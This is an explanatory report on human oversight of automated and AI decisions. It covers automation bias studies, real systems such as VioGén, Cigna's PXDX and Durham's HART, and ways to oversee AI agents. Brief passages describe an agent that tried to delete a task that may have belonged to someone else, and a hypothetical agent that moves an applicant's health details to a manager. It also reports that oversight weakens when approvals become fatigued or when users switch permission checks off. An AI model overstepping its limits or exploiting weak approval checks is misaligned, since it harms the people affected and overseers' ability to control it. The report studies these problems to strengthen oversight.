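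Asking overseers about their own behaviour would not have revealed the problem. Participants who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it than other participants, and the discriminatory AI was rated as fair by its users as the fair AI was by its users. The invented employer should therefore not use a staff survey to find out whether its reviewers defer to the system.

#### What the professionals said afterwards

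The researchers interviewed 13 participants and held workshops with seven of them. When fairness conflicted with their company's interests, the professionals generally put the company first. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. They were more willing to accept AI help with trivial decisions than with important ones, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. They also said they couldn't judge their own decisions or the AI's without learning how those decisions turned out.

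Many overseers believed they were better than the AI at weighing an applicant's characteristics together, for instance by considering age in light of education. Gaudeul and colleagues suspect the AI was better at this. It could combine characteristics in complex ways, but the on-screen explanations graded each one separately, which made the AI look simpler than it was. An overseer who underestimates a system in this way may override it for a bad reason.

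The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) describes a Brussels workshop where outside experts on AI, ethics and design came to see fairness as something an organisation has to keep practising, and as a responsibility of those who use an AI as well as those who build it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend checking overrides for bias and monitoring the combined decisions of people and AI. In the invented example, this means the analyst's monthly figures should cover final decisions as well as the system's ratings.

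### Twenty-seven radiologists

The 27 radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment trusted their AI too much, possibly the opposite of the problem in the hiring experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked them to assign each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

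The last column of the table applies the reported accuracy rates to those 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong | Implied accuracy on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time. The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to Inside Precision Medicine, therefore did about as well as the "AI" they were checking, and the others did worse. Much of the loss came from the radiologists changing about a fifth of the correct suggestions to wrong answers.

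The drop in accuracy was very large, but *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The experiment also had no group that read the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the 12 may simply have been hard to read.

A later study of brain scans suggests that experience can protect people from being misled by an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time without AI and only 23.3% with it. Among moderately experienced readers, the rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. Among very experienced readers, it was 63.3% in both conditions. This result is encouraging,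 but with only 30 readings per group in each condition, the study cannot show that experts are immune.

### When do people and AI beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

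On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. An organisation would therefore have got better results, on average, by using the stronger of the two alone.

The average conceals a large split. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same screen and the same level of AI accuracy for different tasks:

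| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Overseers in the bird task caught enough of the AI's errors to raise accuracy by 17 points. With hotel reviews, people who could do little better than chance had no good way to tell when the AI was wrong. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgment.

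Most of these experiments predate today's language models. There were early signs that the disadvantage was shrinking, and *Confirmation bias* notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Newer evidence does not continue that trend. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which barely overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

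The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies tested the AI alone. The agents may also have made undetected mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the pattern has appeared in two nearly separate bodies of research. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials with physicians, published from 2024 to 2026, and physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of them.

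Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. The hypothetical employer could have the system extract qualifications and dates while recruiters judge what they are worth.

### Physicians and language models

Overall accuracy does not reveal how people respond when the AI is wrong. Two recent experiments with physicians looked at this directly.

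*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

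Physicians who received unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores are averages over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about twice as much. Every participant had taken a 20-hour training course, so the trial cannot show whether training helped, but it does show that the course did not fully protect physicians from bad advice.

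Oversight worked better in the second experiment, at least under some conditions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After answering, they saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and judged whether each source supported CORA's answer. They could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

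In 48 cases, a physician had started with the right answer and CORA disagreed. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they judged that none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 (34.8%) where they thought at least one did.

In the first result, the physicians did what an employer wants from its overseers. They checked the evidence, found that it didn't support the AI, and kept their correct judgment. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Both sets are also small.

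According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those (34%). In the other 61, they had either abandoned a correct answer or been wrong from the start. They also ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right (10%), mostly because they kept their own first answer. CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored about five points higher by always accepting its answer.

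### What helps people catch errors

The ability to do the task alone is probably the best predictor of whether someone will catch an AI's errors. It distinguishes the bird task from the hotel review task, and experience made a large difference with both mammograms and brain scans. In the dermatology study, CORA was wrong in 92 cases. The physician's first answer was also wrong in 44 of them, and none of those 44 ended with a correct answer. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could not predict who would be good at sums, so they had little basis for knowing when to override. The hypothetical employer could test this ability cheaply by having reviewers rate old applications without the system before assigning them to oversight.

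Visible errors are easier to catch, but even a visible error can look well supported. CORA's physicians could read its sources, and did worst when a wrong answer came with a source that seemed to back it. The invented employer could have the same problem, because its software shows reviewers the relevant passages of an application. A passage about "two years at a garage" might seem to justify a low rating for a mechanic even though the next page describes ten more years elsewhere. Reviewers would also need to look at what the software left out.

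The designers of a test decide how visible its errors are. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers look for 36 planted errors in an AI-written paper. The experimenters first removed the errors that a language model had classed as easy to find. This selection makes the test harder than one with a natural mix of errors, and a detection rate from it would mean little without this detail.

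How often errors occur matters in two ways. People may stop looking for rare errors, as airports found with X-ray screeners, and rare errors also leave more correct outputs to spoil. The limit of *d*/19 on wrong overrides in the hiring example holds only for an error rate of 5%. For any share *e* of wrong outputs, if overseers correct a share *d* of those and spoil a share *w* of the correct ones, review reduces errors only if:

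*e* > *w* / (*w* + *d*)

The break-even error rate is 28% for the very experienced radiologists (*d* = 45.5%, *w* = 17.7%) and about 24% for the physicians using CORA. An AI that makes errors less often than that would be more accurate without these reviewers. In most of these experiments, errors were far more frequent than in the invented hiring system, at 50% of the altered set of recommendations in Pakistan, 30% for the mammograms and 12.5% for CORA.

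If the hypothetical reviewers performed like CORA's physicians on all 1,200 applications, they would correct about 20 wrong ratings a day and make about 119 correct ratings wrong. If they reviewed only the 225 flagged applications, they would correct 14 and make 19 wrong. People who see that a system is usually right may override it less often, so real reviewers might spoil fewer correct ratings but might also catch fewer errors. None of these experiments tested this by varying the error rate.

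All of this becomes harder as AI improves. The physicians used a version of CORA that ran on Llama 4 Scout. Chanda and colleagues also tested CORA with GPT-5, without physicians, and it answered 93.0% of a larger set of questions correctly. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that when a system outperforms its overseers, having them review every output is likely to lower accuracy, unless they have information that the system lacks.

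### What a laboratory leaves out

Little was at stake in these experiments. In the Joint Research Centre's study, human resources professionals earned an average of €6.00 and bankers €4.40, and the applicants they rejected lost a few euros rather than a job. The patients in the Pakistan experiment were fictitious. People may take more care when a mistake could harm somebody, but they may also find it safer to agree with the system, because they are easier to blame if they override it and the result is bad.

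The sessions were also short. The physicians in Pakistan had only six cases and more than 12 minutes for each, whereas a reviewer checking all 240 applications at the invented employer would have 90 seconds for each. The trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, lists pressures that can worsen automation bias in medical work, including busy clinics, fatigue on long shifts and financial incentives that favour speed. Most of these are absent in a laboratory, so laboratory results may overstate how well people catch errors.

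Other features of experiments make people look worse at catching errors than they are. Researchers often include an unusually high share of difficult or abnormal cases to get enough data from few participants. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how such a mix might affect radiologists, using equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases, a far higher share of cancers than in ordinary screening. Participants also rarely have time to learn how a system tends to behave. A recruiter who received feedback might learn this over several months.

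Experiments can also remove the main reason for involving a person, which is that the person may have information the AI lacks. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the professionals and the AI the same few facts about each applicant. This made their decisions easier to compare but left the professionals with no information to add. One said in an interview that a real decision would require a CV. The invented reviewers have the whole application and can call an applicant whose certificate the system could not read.

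## What happens to oversight in working organisations?

Evidence on how caseloads, managers and targets affect oversight comes from child welfare screening in the United States, job centres in Poland, police forces in Spain and England, and an American health insurer. The insurer matched claims against a list, the Polish and Spanish systems added up points, and the other two used statistical models trained on past cases. None of them used a language model, but the people checking the outputs, like the reviewers in the invented hiring example, had to decide whether to accept an answer that a computer had already given.

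### A faulty score in Allegheny County

Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities would place the child outside the home or that someone would call about the child again. If the placement score was 18 or more, the system labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

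A software fault then created an experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately. Database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were too high and others too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers overrode 34% of the mandatory screen-in labels, and 43% of those that were wrong, even though overriding required approval. They also compensated for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others.

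"Wrong" here means that the score differed from what the model should have calculated, not necessarily that it was wrong about the child. The investigations provide a partial check on whether it was. Among the screened-in calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and to 15% of the others. The hotline staff had not simply ignored the tool either. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the calls that a correctly calculated score would have labelled mandatory, up from 58%, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%.

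De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the county's records, which contained a family's history even if the fault had removed it from the score. The workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and people hired later might not do as well.

The workers could correct for the fault without noticing it. Someone who read the file and gave the score only some weight would often reach the right decision anyway. But this also meant that the fault could continue. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the real-time overseers were doing their job, but a systemic overseer might have asked why they kept investigating calls with low scores. The county discovered the fault some time after introducing the tool, and had corrected the queries by the time the paper appeared.

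### Six changes in a thousand

Polish job centre counsellors, whose lack of support the EDPS criticised, almost never overrode the system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) combines ministry statistics with interviews with counsellors and unemployed people. Counsellors asked each person questions and ticked answers from a list, and the software then assigned a profile. About a third of people got the third profile, which excluded them from most forms of help. Counsellors could change any profile but changed only 0.58%, and about half had never changed one.

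AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that counsellors mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In December 2014, the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question, and there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. Changing a profile took longer than accepting it, because the counsellor had to type a justification. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded all changes.

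An override might not have achieved much either. A counsellor who moved somebody from the third profile to the second gave them the right to apply for help that the job centre might not have. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people received any active help, such as training or subsidised work, according to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025). The paper compares the algorithm with the law behind it and reconstructs how officials designed it. It also explains that the ministry had no direct authority over local job centres and influenced them through legislation and software. The on-screen warning therefore reached counsellors whom the ministry did not manage.

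However, the figure of 0.58% understates how much the counsellors influenced the results, because they chose which answers to tick. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. For a homeless person, some counsellors ticked "too much competition", some ticked "health restrictions", and others made sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

A single answer could decide which profile a person was put in. Under the scoring rules published in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, anyone with more than 59 points went into the third profile. People got 7 points for saying that they had no chance of finding work and that the agency should find it for them, and none for saying that they had a chance but needed the agency's support. Someone with 55 points from the other questions would go into the third profile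 with the first answer and into the second with the other. If their reply was vague, the counsellor's interpretation of it would have decided their profile, and no override would have appeared in the statistics.

This informal discretion had few safeguards. Unemployed people could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and they had no right to appeal against the profile. In its training material, the ministry presented the formal override partly as a defence against the unemployed, telling counsellors that they could change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers.

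The government withdrew the system in 2019. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled that parliament, not the government, should have defined what data the system could use, and the Supreme Audit Office had found it discriminatory. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Job centre staff had seen the system's faults but had seldom used the override button to correct them.

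### Spain's one-way override

Spanish police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again after she reports him. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes how it worked at the time. An officer filled in a form with 35 risk indicators, and the software added up weighted points and converted the total into one of five risk levels, which determined how much protection the woman received. Officers could raise the level but not lower it.

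This rule stops a careless officer from taking protection away, which is sensible because a missing patrol may lead to a death, whereas an unnecessary one wastes police time. But the rule only helps if officers are willing to raise the level, and they seldom did. Eticas, citing a 2014 study, reports that they left it unchanged in 95% of cases. Ten years later, Spanish officials gave much the same figure to the New York Times, whose investigation also appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

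Workload may be one reason. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the software when the Covid-19 pandemic gave them extra work. Limited police resources may be another reason. The designers set the thresholds partly to match the number of women at each level to the protection the police could provide. An officer who raised a level was asking for patrols that the local force might not have.

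Current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review covered 98 of these killings, and The New York Times found that the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. The ratings could still have been informative, because most women had low ones. In 2021, about 87% of active cases were at the two lowest levels. If that share was typical, the other 13% of cases accounted for 43 of the 98 killings, and a woman with a higher rating was about five times as likely to be killed as one with a lower rating. The true difference in danger may have been greater, since women with higher ratings also received more protection.

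The ratings were therefore informative, and an officer who usually accepted them was not necessarily being lazy. But the ratings still missed more than half of the women in that review. The acceptance rate does not measure how often the officer had heard something in the interview that justified a higher level.

Spain's Interior Ministry has dismissed the Eticas audit as lacking rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, according to an elDiario.es article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. This is a fair objection to general claims about women's experiences, but not to the 95% figure, which came from elsewhere.

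The police switched to a new version, VioGén-2, in October 2024, according to the Spanish Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) set out a new protocol for it, effective from the end of June 2025, and ordered training to update officers' knowledge of risk assessment. The new software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and officers must enter more information, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The change removes the label that was most dangerous for an officer to accept without thinking, but an officer can still accept "low" in the same way.

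### 1.2 seconds per claim

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied claims without opening the patient's file, according to internal documents and former employees cited by ProPublica in 2023. A system called PXDX flagged claims in which the diagnosis did not match a list of accepted tests and treatments. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

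At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. One doctor signed 121,000 of them in roughly 40 hours. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken her more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Neither training nor a better screen could have made her review meaningful at that volume. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, acknowledged that reviewing each denial manually would have meant hiring many more doctors.

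Cigna had little financial reason to do so. Processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. The company gave its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled, and expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna denied his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previous record of a deficiency, though he was unlikely to have one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

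The doctors' signatures served a legal purpose, since many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator said that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to meet the state's requirements. A former executive said that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care as a result. The company did not answer detailed questions about the figures.

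A congressional committee later asked Cigna for documents about PXDX. ProPublica reported that the committee's chair noted that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans ended in the patient's favour. That figure concerns a different review procedure, and people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. The Hospitalist reported that Cigna members also sued the company in California, arguing that it had failed to review their claims thoroughly and fairly.

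### Two forecasts in Durham

Custody officers in Durham, England, had to record their own forecast whenever they used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). The tool classified people under arrest as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending within two years. Those at moderate risk could join a rehabilitation programme and avoid prosecution if they completed it.

*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports early results in which the officer and the tool agreed only 55.5% of the time. The officers clearly did not just copy the tool's forecast, whether they made their own before or after it. They were uneasy about predicting either extreme and chose "moderate" in 61.4% of cases. They also had information the tool lacked, including local knowledge and access to other databases.

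Neither forecaster was very accurate. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%, in a study of people arrested between September 2016 and October 2017. Picking one of the three categories at random would be right only a third of the time, so the campaign group Fair Trials is too harsh when it compares HART's accuracy to flipping a coin in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*. But an accuracy of 53.8% is still a weak basis for deciding whether somebody faces prosecution.

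These figures also give a rough idea of how much good oversight could have added. Let *h* be the share of cases in which only HART was right, and *o* the share in which only the officer was. The two accuracy rates imply *h* − *o* = 1.6 percentage points. If the early agreement rate held throughout the study, *h* + *o* was at most 44.5%, so *o* was at most about 21%. An officer who always knew which forecast to trust could therefore have been right in up to 75% of cases (HART's 53.8% plus 21.4%). An officer who always insisted on their own forecast would have been right in 52.2%. Any gain therefore depended on officers knowing when to disagree with HART, not just on their being willing to.

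Durham Constabulary stopped using HART because of the resources needed to keep refreshing the model and to comply with ethical and legal oversight. Thompson says this happened in September 2020, but Fair Trials reports that the force used the tool until 2021.

### Information, time and protection

| System | Overseer and intervention point | Average time per case | How often the overseer disagreed | What became of it |
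|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Hotline worker, before deciding whether to investigate | No published figure | 34% of "mandatory" labels | The county corrected the fault |
| Polish job centres | Counsellor, at the end of the interview | 5.2 minutes | 0.58% of profiles | Withdrawn in 2019 |
| VioGén, Spain | Police officer, after the woman's report | No published figure | About 5% of ratings | VioGén-2 replaced it from October 2024 |
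| PXDX, Cigna | Company doctor, before the denial | 1.2 seconds | No published figure | Congressional inquiry and a lawsuit |
| HART, Durham | Custody officer, before deciding how to deal with the suspect | No published figure | 44.5% of forecasts | Abandoned in 2020 or 2021 |

The disagreement rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the overseers. Allegheny County's figure covers only the calls with the highest placement scores, and Durham's compares forecasts rather than final decisions.

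Nearly all these overseers had independent information or could have been given it. The Spanish officers had spoken to the woman, the Polish counsellors had the unemployed person in front of them, and Cigna could have shown its doctors the patient's file. The overseers differed in whether they had time to use such information. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that workers in Allegheny County had time to inspect the records. The Polish counsellors had about five minutes for the whole interview, often in an office shared with colleagues.

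Protection for overseers who disagree is harder to judge. Both Allegheny County and Poland made overriding more trouble than accepting, yet workers in Allegheny County overrode a third of the mandatory labels. This may be because a supervisor who approved an override shared responsibility for it if the child later came to harm. The Polish counsellor did not need prior agreement, but she typed a justification that anyone could later hold against her. No study has tested this explanation, and the two groups differed in many other ways. In Durham, disagreeing took no extra effort because officers had to enter a forecast whether or not it matched the tool's.

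Targets can also discourage oversight without mentioning overrides. Cigna's scorecards counted the cases that doctors handled, so opening a file could only make a doctor look slower. Polish job centres could earn extra money for staff bonuses by getting better results, which encouraged counsellors to help the people most likely to find work. A counsellor had little to gain from moving someone out of the third profile. The employer in the invented example would create a similar conflict if it set a quota of 36 applications a day and praised reviewers who finished early.

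Overseers who are short of time may also stop using a system rather than accept what it produces. In Bristol, staff received lists of 30 names from predictive models that the city later abandoned. The Bristol Cable quotes a review by Social Finance in which one employee described checking every name methodically at first, but this took so much time that "I kind of stopped doing that". Another was uncomfortable using the list because nobody could explain where the numbers came from. The reviewers could not find the source code. Counting overrides would not have revealed the problem, because people who ignore a list do not override it.

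### Why do overseers rarely disagree?

If the hypothetical reviewers read all 1,200 applications and changed ratings as rarely as the Polish counsellors changed profiles, they would change seven a day. They could change so few because the system is good or because they are inattentive, but they may also see errors and have reasons to leave them alone.

If the employer knows the error rate, it can rule out the possibility that reviewers changed few ratings because the system was good. Reviewers who change a share *r* of all outputs, when a share *e* is wrong, can have a detection rate of at most *r*/*e*. Here the limit is 0.58% divided by 5%, or about 12%. Even if all seven changes were correct, 53 of the 60 wrong ratings would remain. In Poland, nobody could do this calculation because there was no independent measure of which profile was right.

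When a system's error rate is unknown, comparing how often different offices override it can help. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many Polish job centres the computer effectively made the decision, while in others its output was just one part of a broader assessment. If two offices use the same system for similar people and one overrides it ten times as often as the other, the quality of the system cannot explain the difference. The employer would then need to find out whether one office was inattentive or the other was overriding correct outputs.

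Past faults provide better evidence of attention. In Allegheny County, workers overrode 43% of the mandatory labels that were wrong and 34% of mandatory labels overall, as one would expect if they were using their own information. An employer can make the same comparison whenever it finds a fault. If a software update caused the system to misread driving licences for two weeks in March, an analyst can check whether reviewers changed drivers' ratings more often in those weeks. This costs far less than a planned experiment and requires no seeded errors, but it works only if the employer has kept both the displayed ratings and the original applications.

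The employer could distinguish inattention from reluctance by copying Durham and having reviewers record their own rating for a sample of applications before they see the system's. If their ratings differ from the system's in 60 cases and they override only seven, they are forming their own views but seldom acting on them. They may fear the consequences of overriding the system, or they may trust its ratings more than their own.

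Interviews can help to separate these motives. The Polish and Bristol staff described pressures that logs would not have recorded, although in the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, people's own accounts of how much they relied on an AI did not match their behaviour. A trial would be more convincing. The employer could remove the justification form for half the reviewers for a month, then have a recruiter check the overrides without knowing which group made them. If the reviewers without the form overrode the AI more often and most of the extra overrides were right, the form had been suppressing good corrections. If most were wrong, it had been preventing mistakes, and the employer should look elsewhere for the cause.

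## How can people oversee AI agents that take many actions?

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal that a person has set, using tools such as email, databases and web browsers. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale.

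Suppose the invented employer replaces its rating system with agents that open applications, check documents, write to applicants about missing ones, update records, book interviews and send rejections. When the old system made a mistake, a reviewer had one wrong rating to find. An agent can also do harm through a sequence of steps that each look harmless. For example, it reads a letter in which an applicant explains that she stopped work for cancer treatment. It copies the explanation into her record, which seems helpful, and an hour later it pastes the record into a summary for the hiring manager. The manager now has health information he should not have. A recruiter who approved the steps one at a time, among hundreds of others, would probably have approved all three.

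### Counting the prompts

One recruiter can run several agents at once, and each may ask her for approval. The number of requests, or prompts, that she receives is:

prompts per hour = agents × actions per agent per hour × share of actions that need approval

Suppose one person runs five agents, and each agent takes 180 actions an hour: 144 only read something, 27 make a reversible change to a record, and nine send a message that can't be recalled. If every action needs approval, the person gets 900 prompts an hour, or one every four seconds. Letting the agents read without approval cuts this to 180, or one every 20 seconds, and requiring approval only for messages cuts it to 45, or one every 80 seconds.

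If a proper check takes a minute, she can supervise six agents that ask only about messages, but just one that also asks about changes to records. The table compares six designs for her five agents, assuming each makes two plans an hour.

| Design | Prompts per hour | What the recruiter sees | What gets past her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | 900 | One step at a time | Rare harmful steps among routine ones, and harm that builds up over several steps |
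| Approving each plan | 10 | The steps an agent intends to take | Departures from the plan, and details it leaves out |
| Permission tiers | 45 | Messages, because nobody can recall them | Harm from reading files and changing records |
| Alerts from an automated monitor | Depends on the monitor | Actions that the software flags | Whatever the monitor misses |
| Spending or time limits | None until an agent reaches the limit | The limit beforehand and the log afterwards | Mistakes within the limit |
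| Stop function | None | Whatever makes her suspect a fault | Everything the agents did before the stop |

### Do people read what they approve?

The AI company Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its agent for writing software, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. By default, the agent used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of the prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

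Most commands are safe, so these rates alone do not show that anyone was careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

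Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands. They were working in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own projects. But Anthropic estimates that ordinary users make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so many users will pass the fiftieth prompt.

Many users also get rid of the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and almost all of them had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. An employer that relies on approvals should therefore specify who may create such rules, or its recruiters may approve far less than the policy suggests.

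### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People who give an agent more freedom may still be watching it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

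Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That could improve oversight, because a recruiter who does not have to answer a prompt every few seconds can follow what an agent is doing over several steps, and might notice an applicant's health information moving from one document to another.

But the figures are also consistent with less reassuring explanations. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so she has less need to interrupt. When she stops approving each action, she may interrupt where she would once have refused, and catch no more faults than before. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often, or interrupt because they have changed their minds. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* notes that manual approval was the default setting, so part of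 the trend may be people adjusting the product to their taste.

Timing matters as well. An approval comes before the action, whereas an interruption may come after it. Let *a* be the share of harmful actions that a person would refuse if asked, *m* the share she would notice while watching, and *t* the share of those that she notices in time to prevent harm. Watching prevents more harm only if:

*m* × *t* > *a*

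If she would refuse 13.6% of harmful actions when asked for approval, as the testers did, and would notice half of them while watching, then watching stops more harm only if she notices more than 27% of that half in time. This should be easy when the agent is editing a draft, but impossible when it has just sent a rejection. It makes sense to watch agents do work that people can undo, and to require approval for the rest.

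### Plans

People examine plans much more critically than single commands. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often, and they concern what the user wants rather than the wording of a command. However, the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch problems, because a user may reject a safe plan if she prefers another approach.

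IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan instead of just accepting or rejecting it. This seems sensible because a recruiter who disagrees with one step of a twelve-step plan can correct that step without starting again.

A plan that is broadly right can still be wrong in its details. One Anthropic user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computing task. The agent tried to delete the task with the closest matching name, although it might have belonged to someone else. In the hiring example, the recruiter might approve a plan to "reject applicants for driving jobs who have no licence", and the agent might then reject 30 drivers whose scanned licences it could not read. The recruiter would not find this error by spending six minutes on the plan, but might find it by checking a list of the 30 names. The employer could require the agent to present such a list before it acts, and to ask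 for approval again if the number is much higher than the plan implied.

### Permission tiers

Tiers reserve approval for the actions that matter most. IMDA recommends a checkpoint before four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as a final decision in healthcare or law;
- irreversible actions, such as making a payment or sending a message;
- unusual actions, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the task;
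- actions for which the user has set a boundary of her own, such as purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent uses tiers of permission in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files freely. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent for a project. When the agent proposes a complicated command, it explains the command and any side effects in plain language. If the explanation is accurate, a user who cannot interpret the command can still judge whether she wants the result.

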